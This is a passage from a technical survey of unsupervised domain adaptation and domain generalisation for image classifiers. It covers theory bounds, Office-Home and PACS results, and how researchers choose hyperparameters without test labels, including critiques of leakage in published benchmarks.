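Ganin and colleagues implement this by adding a gradient reversal layer between the backbone and the domain classifier, with otherwise standard training. The layer passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the training signal by −1 on the way back, so a change to the backbone that would have helped the domain classifier is reversed and hinders it.

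In a toy example, the source data were two interlocking half-moons of points, and the target data were the same shapes rotated by 35°. An ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, while DANN classified every point in both domains correctly.

### Entropy and pseudo-labels

Another group of methods uses the classifier's own predictions on the target images. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$ for target image $i$. Entropy minimisation adds the loss

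$$-\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\log p_{ik},$$

where $n_t$ is the number of target images and $K$ the number of classes. With the 65 classes of Office-Home, an image contributes 0 if the classifier is certain and $\log 65\approx 4.17$ if it considers every class equally likely. The loss pushes the boundaries between classes away from the target images. It is also zero if the classifier confidently calls everything a mug, so some methods add a term that rewards using all the classes.

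With pseudo-labels, the classifier's best guess $\hat y_i$ becomes the training label of target image $i$, and the loss is the usual cross-entropy:

$$-\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\log p_{i\hat y_i}.$$

This works if most of the guesses are right and the wrong ones follow no pattern. If a classifier trained on photographs mistakes most sketched horses for dogs, it will train on hundreds of sketched horses labelled "dog" and become more confident in the mistake. *COSMO* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main weakness of source-free methods, which have no source labels to correct it. For each image, *COSMO* combines the classifier's prediction with CLIP's and gives more weight to the more confident one, while noting that confidence doesn't guarantee correctness.

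### A bound on the target error

The theory behind alignment comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider two-class problems and a fixed set $\mathcal H$ of classifiers to choose from. For every classifier $h$ in the set,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda .$$

The left side is the target error, which nobody can measure without target labels. $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the source error, which is easy to measure.

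The middle term measures how different the domains are for the classifiers in $\mathcal H$. Any two of these classifiers disagree at some rate on source images and at some rate on target images. The divergence $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is twice the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of classifiers. Calculating it requires no labels, because it compares classifiers only with one another.

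The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal H$ can achieve. If it is large, no classifier in the set does well on both domains, and a low source error does not imply a low target error. With a source error of 0.10, a divergence of 0.40 and a $\lambda$ of 0.05, the target error is at most 0.10 + 0.40/2 + 0.05 = 0.35.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target. That rate differs from their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. They can disagree on a source example only if at least one of them is wrong, so their source disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

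Estimating the divergence from finite samples adds a further term. If $m$ is the number of images from each domain, $v$ measures how flexible $\mathcal H$ is (its VC dimension) and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, the term is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}} .$$

With 4,000 images per domain (about the size of most Office-Home domains), $v = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 2.7. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at this scale, and deep networks are far more flexible than $v = 100$ implies. The bound is still useful for identifying the quantities that matter.

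It also predicts that more unlabelled target images should help. Kalluri and colleagues tested this on larger datasets and found that using only a quarter of the target images usually lowered accuracy by less than one point. They suspect the methods' training objectives are the reason extra images help so little. In DANN and related methods, the domain classifier's accuracy stopped improving at about the same quantity of data.

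### The A-distance

Researchers commonly estimate the gap between two domains with the A-distance, a simpler relative of the divergence in the bound. They train a classifier to tell source images from target images, measure its error $e$ on images held back from training, and compute

$$\hat d_A=2(1-2e).$$

Suppose the test uses 100 photographs and 100 clipart images, and the classifier assigns 190 of the 200 to the correct domain. Then $e=0.05$ and the distance is $2(1-0.10)=1.8$. A classifier that guesses at random has $e=0.5$ and gives a distance of 0, and a perfect one gives the maximum of 2.

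The result depends on the features and on the classifier. A weak classifier may miss a difference that a stronger one would find.

### How alignment can match the wrong classes

A low source error and perfectly aligned features don't guarantee a low target error. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) prove this in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* with an example on the number line. Source points are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. Target points are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ belong to class 1. One rule, "class 1 lies between −½ and 1½", classifies both domains perfectly.

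Adding 1 to every source point and subtracting 1 from every target point aligns the two domains. Both then cover the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so no test could tell them apart. But the source point −0.25, in class 1, and the target point 1.75, in class 0, both move to 0.75. The classes conflict like this across the whole interval, so any classifier that is right about a source point is wrong about the target point in the same place, and its two error rates add up to 1. Alignment has reduced the bound's divergence term to 0 but raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

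Different class proportions cause a similar problem, and Zhao and colleagues prove that alignment then forces a trade-off between source and target error. If a network classifies every PACS photograph correctly and aligns photographs and sketches perfectly, it must assign each class to the same share of sketches as photographs. People make up 26% of the photographs and houses 17%, but only 4% of the sketches show people and 2% show houses. The network would therefore wrongly label at least 36% of the sketches as people or houses.

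Real methods never align features perfectly, so they can avoid the worst of this. But alignment can also fail outside contrived examples with mirrored classes. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) includes a case in which alignment does worse than random guessing, even though ordinary training on the source would have generalised to the target. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) concludes more generally that successful adaptation often depends entirely on assumptions about things nobody can observe.

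### The first results on Office-Home

Venkateswara and colleagues introduced Office-Home together with their own method, Domain Adaptive Hashing (DAH). DAH gives each image a code of 64 binary digits and classifies a target image by comparing its code with those of source images. Training combines an MMD loss, an entropy loss and a loss that gives source images of the same class similar codes. Over the twelve Office-Home tasks, DAH averaged 45.54%, DANN 44.94% and DAN, which relies on MMD, 43.46%. The best method that used fixed features, an earlier form of CORAL, averaged 37.91%.

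Without its entropy loss, DAH fell to 42.69%, below DAN. The entropy loss improved results on all twelve tasks, so at least that component seems to help. DAH's lead over DANN is less convincing, because DANN scores highest on five of the twelve tasks, including all three with Art as the source, although Venkateswara and colleagues write that DAH "consistently outperforms the baselines". They also don't include a network trained only on the source, so their comparison can't show how much any of the deep methods gained from the target images.

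DAH's accuracy on each task depended heavily on the source:

| Source | Target: Art | Target: Clipart | Target: Product | Target: Real-World |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Art | – | 31.64 | 40.75 | 51.73 |
| Clipart | 34.69 | – | 51.93 | 52.79 |
| Product | 29.91 | 39.63 | – | 60.71 |
| Real-World | 44.99 | 45.13 | 62.54 | – |

With Product as the target, accuracy was 40.75% from Art and 62.54% from Real-World, a difference of almost 22 points, compared with a gap of 0.6 between DAH and DANN on the overall average. Similar style is the obvious explanation, since Product and Real-World are both photographs, but the number of labelled images may also account for some of the difference. Real-World has 1.8 times as many as Art. Clipart, which has about as many as Real-World but does not consist of photographs, reached 51.93%, about halfway between the two.

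### Results in 2025 and 2026

Scores have roughly doubled since 2017, and much of the rise comes from better backbones. In the results that Li, Peng and colleagues collected, a network trained only on the source domain averages 59.3%, well above DAH. SHOT raises this to 71.9%, and TPDS, a source-free method from 2024, reaches 73.5%. *Closing the Confusion Loop* (2026) lists the same TPDS result under ResNet-50.

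Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, score higher. *Consistent Assistant Domains Transformer for Source-free Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports 81.7% for its method, CADTrans, using the transformer ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet. *VirDA* (2025) reports 81.1% for a transformer baseline that trains all 86 million of its weights and 79.6% for a method that trains only 1.5 million.

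The highest scores come from methods that use CLIP. CLIP can classify Office-Home images without training on the dataset, by comparing each image with the names of the 65 classes. This zero-shot method averages 79.1%, more than any of the ResNet-50 results above.

| Method | Backbone, or CLIP version | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source only | ResNet-50 | 59.3% |
| SHOT | ResNet-50 | 71.9% |
| TPDS | ResNet-50 | 73.5% |
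| VirDA | ViT | 79.6% |
| CADTrans | ViT-B | 81.7% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 79.1% |
| COSMO | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 86.4% |
| DAMP | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87.1% |
| COSMO | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 88.4% |

Adaptation still improves on zero-shot classification. With the same version of CLIP, COSMO scores 7.3 points higher, and *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026) reports a gain of 8.4 points for its own method. The last two rows use a stronger version of CLIP, so their scores aren't comparable with the 79.1%. Methods that use CLIP can also be mistaken for ResNet-50 methods when only the adapted network is named. *Closing the Confusion Loop*, for example, adapts a ResNet-50 with guidance from a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP.

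CLIP has also almost removed the effect of the source. These are the accuracies with Product as the target:

| Method | From Art | From Clipart | From Real-World |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAH (2017) | 40.8% | 51.9% | 62.5% |
| Source only | 67.0% | 60.2% | 78.2% |
| SHOT | 77.9% | 78.0% | 84.5% |
| COSMO, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 92.6% | 92.4% | 92.7% |

The range shrinks from 22 points to 0.3. Zero-shot CLIP scores 86.5% on Product without using any source images, which probably explains most of the change. What COSMO learns about products from the labelled source images depends little on the style of those images. The twelve tasks were meant to measure transfer from one Office-Home domain to another, but they mostly measure something else when the system includes CLIP.

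Adaptation also helps less when the backbone is better, even without CLIP. For Art → Product, Kalluri and colleagues trained networks on the source alone and reached 53.3% with ResNet-50 and 72.6% with Swin, a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same ImageNet images. The best adaptation method added nearly 10 points to the ResNet-50 baseline (18% in relative terms) and about 6 points to the Swin baseline (8%), so an unadapted Swin beats the best adapted ResNet-50 by almost 10 points. The ranking of methods also changed with the backbone, and older, simpler methods often matched or beat newer ones.

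### Choosing settings without target labels

Every method above has settings, such as the weight of the alignment loss and the number of training steps. The natural way to choose them, by trying several values and keeping those with the best accuracy on the target, requires target labels, which UDA assumes are unavailable. Someone who had a few labelled target images would do better to train on them than to use them to choose settings.

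Some researchers set loss weights by a rule. Sun and Saenko weight the CORAL loss so that the CORAL and classification losses are roughly equal at the end of training. Venkateswara and colleagues trained a domain classifier and chose the MMD loss weight that gave the classifier the largest error. They set the weight of the entropy loss to 1.

A more general solution is a validator, a score that stands in for target accuracy. Reverse validation labels the target images with the adapted classifier, trains a second classifier from those labels back to the source, and checks it against the true source labels. Deep embedded validation (DEV) computes the loss on held-back source images and gives more weight to those that resemble target images. Soft neighbourhood density (SND) looks for target features that form dense clusters. Information maximisation (IM) uses only the predictions on the $N$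 target images:

$$\mathrm{IM}=H\!\Big(\frac1N\sum_i p_i\Big)-\frac1N\sum_i H(p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the list of class probabilities for image $i$ and $H$ is entropy. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and uses all the classes about equally. On Office-Home it can't exceed $\log 65\approx4.17$. A classifier that swapped the names of all the classes, calling every mug a backpack and so on, would get the same score as a perfect one, because nothing in the formula refers to the right answers.

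Similar methods can help choose the source domain and the backbone before adaptation. *PAS* (Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester, 2026) averages the source features of each class to get one centre per class, then finds the distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from each target image to its nearest and second-nearest centres. The score is the average of $(d_2-d_1)/d_2$ over all target images. An image at distances 0.3 and 0.5 contributes 0.4, while one equally far from both centres contributes 0. Unlike the A-distance, this score can change when source and target swap roles, as accuracy does. For example, DAH scored 40.75% from Art to Product but 29.91% from Product to Art. *PAS* reports a strong correlation between its score and accuracy after adaptation. However, an image near the wrong centre can score as well as one near the right centre.

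### What happened when researchers removed the target labels

Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 UDA papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021, 35 of which had official code. In 30 cases the code chose settings by accuracy on the full set of target labels (oracle selection), and in three more it used target labels in another way. Only 11 of the 35 papers described how settings were chosen, and only two of those descriptions matched the code. Six papers claimed to use reverse validation, DEV or a related label-free method, but the code for five of them used target labels.

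They then ran methods from 20 papers under equal conditions, with a ResNet-50 and a random search of 100 settings for each method and task. At first they kept oracle selection, which uses target labels to choose the settings. On Office-Home, source-only training averaged 62.6%, DANN 65.7% and the best method, MCC, 69.8%. Even with this help from target labels, seven of the 29 variants did worse than source-only training. Papers from 2021 had reported average leads of up to 32.5 points over source-only training on a single task, but the largest such lead in the new experiments was 12.7 points. Part of the earlier advantage apparently came from baselines that nobody had tuned carefully.

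Next, the researchers used validators instead of target labels, this time to choose the method as well as its settings. The first three columns below come from four Office-Home tasks, after they discarded models with poor accuracy on the source domain.

| Task | Chosen by IM | Chosen by DEV | Best available (IM runs) | Source only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Art → Product | 68.2% | 61.0% | 73.8% | 69.1% |
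| Clipart → Real-World | 66.9% | 61.8% | 75.3% | 67.5% |
| Product → Art | 50.2% | 53.5% | 66.5% | 59.5% |
| Real-World → Clipart | 49.5% | 50.5% | 59.5% | 45.0% |

On average, the models selected by IM scored about 10 points lower than the best model available. SND did far worse, selecting models with 1.5% accuracy, which is what guessing among 65 classes would give. These models put every target image into a single cluster, which produces a high SND score. In three of the four tasks, the models selected by IM and SND both did worse than the source-only model, which uses no adaptation. The source-only figures come from a different part of the target images, so differences of a point or less mean little.

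Results are better when a researcher has already chosen a method. Using the validator DEV to choose settings for MCC reduced accuracy by an average of only 3.3 points over 11 tasks from three benchmarks. MCC outperformed source-only training on Office-Home by 7.2 points, so much of that gain might remain. Most other pairings of method and validator were less reliable, and the loss often varied by ten points or more between tasks.

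These experiments predate the CLIP-based methods, so the same losses may not apply to those methods. Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) have since built a benchmark, *SKADA-Bench*, around realistic validation on several kinds of data. To save computing time, Kalluri and colleagues instead kept the settings recommended in the original papers. They used separate test images, which prevents one form of overfitting, but any settings originally chosen with target labels remain in place.

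### Why adaptation and leave-one-domain-out scores aren't comparable

With a ResNet-50 on Office-Home, ordinary training (ERM) averaged 67.5% in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's leave-one-domain-out evaluation, and DANN averaged 65.7% in Musgrave and colleagues' UDA evaluation. This difference is not evidence that seeing the target images does harm.

The two averages differ mainly because leave-one-domain-out training uses more labelled images. When Product is the test domain, it has 11,149 labelled images from three domains, while the UDA task Art → Product has 2,427 from one. DANN also trains on the unlabelled Product images, but these have to make up for having less than a quarter of the labels and one style instead of three. The leave-one-domain-out average is also a mean of four accuracies, while the UDA average is a mean of twelve and includes difficult pairs, such as Product → Art, that have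 no counterpart in a leave-one-domain-out run.

Even scores for the same pairs can differ. Xu and colleagues also averaged over twelve pairs to score single-source domain generalisation, so their ERM score should in principle match the source-only score in a UDA paper. They list 54.5%, whereas Li, Peng and colleagues list 59.3% and Musgrave and colleagues measured 62.6%. When Kalluri and colleagues switched off the adaptation losses in several published programs, the remaining source-only training should have given equal accuracies, but the results varied widely. One program had a deeper classifier, another averaged predictions over ten crops of each test image, and a third altered its source images more strongly during training.

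A fair test of what the target images add would compare two classifiers, only one of which had trained on those images, with the same labelled sources, backbone, test images and method of choosing settings. Multi-source UDA is the closest match to leave-one-domain-out evaluation because both can train on the same three labelled domains. A method's name doesn't indicate whether it used target images, since DANN and CORAL also appear in domain generalisation tables, where they align the source domains with one another without using any target images.

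## How are settings chosen without looking at the test domain?

In domain generalisation, a researcher who wants a classifier for sketches can't use its performance on sketches to choose the learning rate, when to stop training or any other setting. The label-free scores from unsupervised domain adaptation are also ruled out, because they need unlabelled target images. The researcher can therefore use only the source domains to choose settings.

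### Why ordinary validation can mislead

Choosing settings by accuracy on validation images held back from the training data normally works because those images come from the same distribution as the test images. When Sketch is the held-out domain, however, the validation images are photographs, paintings and cartoons. High accuracy on them shows that a classifier has learned those three styles, but not whether it has learned anything useful for sketches.

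Colored MNIST, an artificial benchmark made from handwritten digits, shows how badly choosing settings by validation on the source domains can fail. The task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that relies on shape gets at most 75%. Each digit is also red or green, and the colour matches the label in 90% of images in one source domain, 80% in the other, and 10% in the hardest test domain. A classifier that uses only colour would score about 85% in validation and 10% in the test, while one that uses only shape would score 75% in both, so selecting by validation accuracy would favour the colour classifier.

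When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on source images, ERM scored 10.0% on the reversed domain and IRM, a method designed for such cases, scored 10.1%. When they chose settings on labelled test images instead, ERM rose to 30.0% and IRM to 65.2%, so IRM's large advantage depended on how they chose the settings.

When sketches are the test domain in PACS, validation on the other three styles can still favour a classifier that relies too much on fur texture, which sketches lack, although no feature in PACS is reversed so neatly.

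### Why an algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete

When a method adds an extra loss to training, its behaviour depends on the weight given to that loss. With a weight of zero it is ordinary training, and with a very large weight it may not learn the classes at all. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore treat the choice of settings as part of the learning problem. Like other learning, this choice requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data, and making good assumptions of this kind is the purpose of domain generalisation. They call an algorithm "incomplete" if its inventors leave the choice to the user.

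They also complained that many papers did not describe how the researchers had chosen their settings, so readers could not rule out the use of test data. According to *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021), researchers traditionally chose settings using the entire test domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended that researchers who propose an algorithm also specify a rule for choosing its settings. They added that anyone who uses test labels for this should disclose it and limit access to those labels. They also compared three rules already in use, though researchers had seldom made clear which one they followed.

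### Training-domain validation

Suppose Sketch is the held-out domain and there are 20 settings to compare. The researcher trains one classifier per setting on 80% of the photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tests each on the remaining 20%, a pooled set of about 1,212 images. Only the classifier with the highest accuracy on these images is then tested on the sketches.

Choosing settings by validation error on source images assumes that source and test images have similar distributions. Source error is only one of the three terms in Ben-David and colleagues' bound on target error. If two classifiers have the same source error but one relies on features that differ more between the domains, this rule rates them equally.

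### Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation

This rule rehearses the real test within the source domains. For each setting, the researcher trains one classifier on photographs and paintings and tests it on cartoons, trains another on photographs and cartoons and tests it on paintings, and trains a third on paintings and cartoons and tests it on photographs. If $R_i(h)$ is the accuracy on source domain $i$ after training on the other sources with settings $h$, the score over $S$ source domains is

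$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}R_i(h).$$

The researcher keeps the settings with the highest score, retrains on all three source domains and only then tests on sketches.

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation assumes that the source and test domains are all drawn from a wider distribution over domains, and that the aim is good average performance on new draws. This fits the purpose of domain generalisation better than training-domain validation does, but three styles are too small a sample to reveal much about the distribution of all styles. One of the three is also photographs, which most ImageNet-trained classifiers already handle well. Each validation run trains on only two domains, and the best settings for two may not be the best for three. The method also takes more compute, since comparing 20 settings for one held-out domain requires training 61 networks, including the final one, instead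 of 20.

### Oracle selection

The third rule chooses the classifier with the best accuracy on labelled images from the test domain. When Sketch is held out, the choice uses 20% of the sketches, about 786 images, and the final score uses the other 80%. The validation images then match the test distribution, but the researcher has used labels that are supposed to be unavailable in domain generalisation.

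Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider choosing settings by test-domain accuracy a valid way to benchmark. They include it to show what a better selection rule might achieve. To keep it from becoming ordinary supervised learning on sketches, they evaluated each setting on the test domain only once, at the end of training, for a total of 20 evaluations per algorithm. Using test accuracy to decide when to stop training as well would give many more chances to pick a classifier that scored well by luck. They also tried limiting the number of labelled test images instead, but the results varied too much to be useful.

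### The DomainBed experiment

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 2020 study compared nine algorithms on seven datasets: PACS, Office-Home, VLCS, two versions of MNIST, the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita, and DomainNet, a much larger collection with six styles. For each algorithm and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. Learning rates, for example, ranged from 0.00001 to about 0.0003, and batch sizes from 8 to about 45. They ran the whole search three times. Most papers repeat only the training, so one method may have beaten another because its random search happened to find better settings.

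This required training 45,900 networks. The seven datasets have 31 domains in total, so holding out each one in turn accounts for 16,740 networks (9 × 20 × 3 × 31). The rest were presumably trained for cross-validation.

These are the results for ERM, with the last column averaging over all seven datasets:

| Selection rule | Art painting | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | PACS | Office-Home | All datasets |
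| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training-domain validation | 88.1 | 77.9 | 97.8 | 79.1 | 85.7 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | 83.9 | 78.6 | 97.3 | 73.5 | 83.3 | 67.3 | 63.8 |
| Oracle selection | 87.8 | 82.8 | 97.6 | 80.4 | 87.1 | 67.1 | 68.9 |

On Office-Home, the choice of selection rule made no measurable difference. The three averages are within 0.4 points of one another, and the standard errors are 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle had the lowest average, which is possible because its settings were chosen on one part of the test domain and scored on another.

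The selection rule mattered more on PACS. Compared with training-domain validation, cross-validation lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, with nearly all of the drop on paintings and sketches. Oracle selection raised it by 1.4 points, mostly on cartoons. Accuracy on photos hardly changed under either rule.

The overall averages exaggerate how much the rule matters for natural images. Colored MNIST alone accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost with cross-validation. Together with Terra Incognita, it accounts for about 1.7 of the 2 points gained with the oracle.

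### Does the one-point claim hold under every rule?

The study's best-known finding is that no algorithm improved on ERM's overall average by more than one point under any of the three selection rules. Under training-domain validation, the best competitor was CORAL, at 67.2% against ERM's 67.0%. MMD was the best under the other two rules, beating ERM by 0.9 points under cross-validation (64.7% against 63.8%) and by 0.5 points under oracle selection (69.4% against 68.9%).

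The 0.9 is close to the limit, but it comes from Colored MNIST, where MMD beat ERM by 8.4 points. Averaged over the other six datasets, MMD scores lower than ERM under both rules.

The claim is about the average over seven datasets and doesn't hold for every one. For example, Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains, scored 69.0% on Office-Home with training-domain validation, 1.5 points above ERM.

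Giving every algorithm the same number of trials also slightly favours those with fewer settings. ERM has four settings to search and DANN has at least five more, so 20 random trials cover ERM's possibilities much more densely. This is a minor worry, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no significant improvement from running more than 20 trials.

Rankings on a single dataset can depend heavily on the rule for choosing settings. GroupDRO, which gives extra weight to the source domains with the largest errors, came eighth of nine on PACS under training-domain validation, with 84.1%, but first under oracle selection, with 87.2%. The change in settings alone raised its accuracy on sketches from 72.1% to 80.6%. A paper that compared oracle-selected GroupDRO with ERM's usual 85.7% would report a lead of 1.5 points, but the lead is 0.1 points with oracle selection for both.

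### Why later papers quote 85.5 and 66.5

Most later papers report ERM at 85.5% on PACS and 66.5% on Office-Home, rather than 85.7% and 67.5%. These figures come from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 2021 conference version, for which they added five algorithms and reran the whole study, training 58,000 networks. Their conclusion stayed the same, since no algorithm beat ERM's overall average by more than one point and none of the improvements was statistically significant.

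*Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* reports 69.3% on Office-Home for its own method. That is 2.8 points above the 2021 baseline run, which the paper uses for comparison, but 1.8 points above the 2020 run of the same baseline.

### How well does source accuracy predict accuracy on PACS?

If training-domain validation works, classifiers with higher accuracy on the source domains should also do better on the held-out domain. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, by Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (May 2026), examines this directly. Their method uses "representation transplants", which alter an image's features to imitate how they might look in another domain. They saved classifiers at many points in training and plotted each one's source error against its held-out error.

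On PACS, source error was nearly always between 2% and 5%, while error on the held-out domain ranged from about 2% to 34%. Much of that range comes from differences between the test domains, with Photo at about 3% and Sketch at roughly 15% to 30%. These differences don't affect model selection, because the classifiers being compared are all meant for the same test domain. But even on a single held-out domain, classifiers with the same source error differed by about 20 percentage points in test error, and training-domain validation cannot distinguish between them.

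The narrow range of source errors is a problem in itself. With Sketch held out and 1,212 validation images, an error of 3% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03\times 0.97}{1212}}\approx 0.5 \text{ points}.$$

Many of the differences in validation accuracy are therefore noise, even as measures of how well the classifiers handle the source styles.

These classifiers all came from one unusual method, so the spread may be smaller for ordinary training. But *Ensemble of Averages* (2021) also found a poor rank correlation between validation and test accuracy across separately trained classifiers on PACS and Terra Incognita, with or without averaging the network's weights over the course of training. Rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the classifiers in the same order.

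*Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks* helps explain why with a variant of PACS that withholds a different style for each class, rather than one style completely, so that training might include sketched horses but no sketched dogs. In this variant, the classifier chosen by validation on source images was about as good as the oracle's choice. Validation seems much more reliable when it includes every style, even if some combinations of class and style are missing.

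Choosing settings without the test domain may lower accuracy by less than a spread of 20 points suggests, since the oracle improved ERM by only 1.4 points on PACS. But that oracle chose among 20 classifiers that had finished training, so a better rule could gain more than 1.4 points.

### Other rules that use only source data

*A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) replaces plain validation accuracy with validation loss plus an MMD term, which penalises classifiers whose features differ between domains. On PACS, this rule picked slightly better classifiers than training-domain validation for seven of twelve algorithms. This is very weak evidence that the rule is better, because if the two rules were equally good, it would still do better on seven or more algorithms about 39% of the time.

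Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, instead change the validation set by pairing each image with one from another class that has similar domain-specific features. In Colored MNIST, a red digit from one class is paired with a red digit from the other, so colour no longer predicts the label and a classifier that relies on it loses its advantage. With training batches balanced in the same way, ordinary training reached 69.7% accuracy on the domain where the link between colour and label is reversed, close to the maximum of 75%. Pairing can expose a misleading clue that is already present in the source images, but a validation set made of photographs, paintings and cartoons still contains no sketches.

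Krueger and colleagues suggested choosing settings on a different dataset. For example, a method could be tuned on Office-Home and then applied to PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that how well this works depends on how closely related the datasets are.

### Leakage through the search range

A researcher can follow training-domain validation exactly and still use information from the test domain. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues point out that this can happen through the range of settings, which must be chosen before the search begins. Suppose sketches are the test domain, and a first, wide search shows that low learning rates do best on them. The researcher narrows the range accordingly, which saves computing time, and then picks from 20 candidates within it by accuracy on the source domains. All 20 already suit sketches, but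 readers can't tell this from the published description.

Changing a range can be legitimate. Yu and colleagues themselves lowered the range for the weight of the MMD loss by a factor of ten because the training loss would not go down otherwise, a problem that is visible without looking at any test images. But readers usually see only the final range, not the reason for it.

The design of a method can leak information in the same way. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) uses the original RSC paper as a case study. RSC switches off some of a network's features during training so that it learns to use others. Its inventors compared ways of choosing which features to switch off, using average accuracy on the held-out PACS domains. Ordinary training scored 79.9%. Switching off random features scored 81.1%, switching off the most active features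 82.0%, and switching off those with the largest gradients 82.9%. They adopted the last version. Each comparison is a sensible experiment, but together they amount to oracle selection of the method's main component.

RSC's published average on PACS with a ResNet-50 was 87.8%, but in the 2021 DomainBed results it was 85.2%, slightly below ERM. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole 2.6-point drop to leakage. RSC did well in some of Yu and colleagues' later comparisons with self-supervised backbones, so it probably doesn't just happen to suit PACS.

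The textbook by Mucsányi and colleagues also lists subtler ways the test domain can influence the choice of settings. A researcher might choose settings after looking through the test images, or after reading which published methods score well on them. Anyone in the field can do the latter, since researchers have been testing on the same four PACS domains since 2017. They consider this less serious than repeated testing within one paper, which seems right, but the effect accumulates across papers.

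If 20 methods were equally good, and each one's PACS average had a standard error of 0.5 points, as ERM's does, the highest of the 20 scores would be roughly 0.9 points too high on average, by luck alone. More repeats would reduce this error. They would not help where inventors kept the ideas that worked on these four styles, and so produced a method that really is better on them but no better on a fifth.

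### Testing each classifier on several domains

Yu and colleagues propose testing each trained classifier on more than one unseen domain. Settings that happen to suit several domains at once are harder to find than settings that suit one.

Researchers measured the possible leakage of test-domain information on DomainNet and on NICO++, a set of photographs whose six domains are conditions and surroundings such as dim light, grass and water. They divided each dataset into two groups of three domains, trained on one group and tested on the other. They chose settings first by validation on the source domains and then by test accuracy, and took the difference in accuracy as the possible leakage. When they chose by test accuracy, they could pick different settings for each domain if they tested on one at a time, but had to pick one compromise if they tested on two or three together.

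| Test domains | Accuracy with source validation | Leakage, one at a time | Two together | Three together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 39.94% | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 41.64% | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 74.28% | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 76.71% | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

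Going from one test domain to three reduced the leakage by between 35% and 79%. Some reduction was almost certain, because a compromise can't beat separate choices. If $A_k(h)$ is the accuracy on test domain $k$ with settings $h$, then

$$\max_h \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_k(h)\;\le\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_h A_k(h).$$

Suppose one setting gives 50% on clipart and 60% on paintings, and another gives 54% and 57%. Choosing the better setting for each domain gives an average of 57%, while the best single setting averages 55.5%. The experiment measures the size of this effect, which is small in absolute terms. Even the worst case starts at 1.26 points, though that is still more than the gap between many published methods.

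Testing on two domains at once helps little with PACS or Office-Home, because each has only four domains. Only two would be left for training, so the score would also reflect the shortage of source styles. Yu and colleagues kept ordinary leave-one-domain-out evaluation for both datasets and held out pairs of domains only in DomainNet and NICO++.

### Is benchmarking domain generalisation self-contradictory?

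Mucsányi and colleagues raise a more basic objection. To find out whether a method works on unseen domains, a researcher has to test it on one, and afterwards that domain is no longer unseen. They conclude that benchmarking domain generalisation is "contradictory".

They reply that researchers have to monitor progress somehow, and suggest limiting the damage by using the test domain about once per project and doing all tuning on the source domains. This answers much of the objection, because a single test whose result influences no later decision does not make the classifier any better suited to the test domain, so its score is a fair measurement. The contradiction appears when someone reads the score, changes the method and tests again on the same images.

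Because researchers will keep reading one another's scores, the textbook also suggests giving them less information. A benchmark's organisers could keep the test images on a private server and publish only the ranking, or add random noise to each accuracy before releasing it. However, noise large enough to hide a one-point difference would also hide nearly every difference between ERM and its competitors in DomainBed.

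The last suggestion is to replace the test data from time to time. Scores from different years would then no longer be directly comparable, but Mucsányi and colleagues point out that medical researchers deal with the same problem. No two clinical trials use the same patients, and researchers use statistical tests to decide whether one drug did better than another. For PACS, this would mean collecting new sets of drawings, ideally in styles that no earlier paper had tested, and running ERM again on each set.

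## Do specialised methods beat ordinary training?

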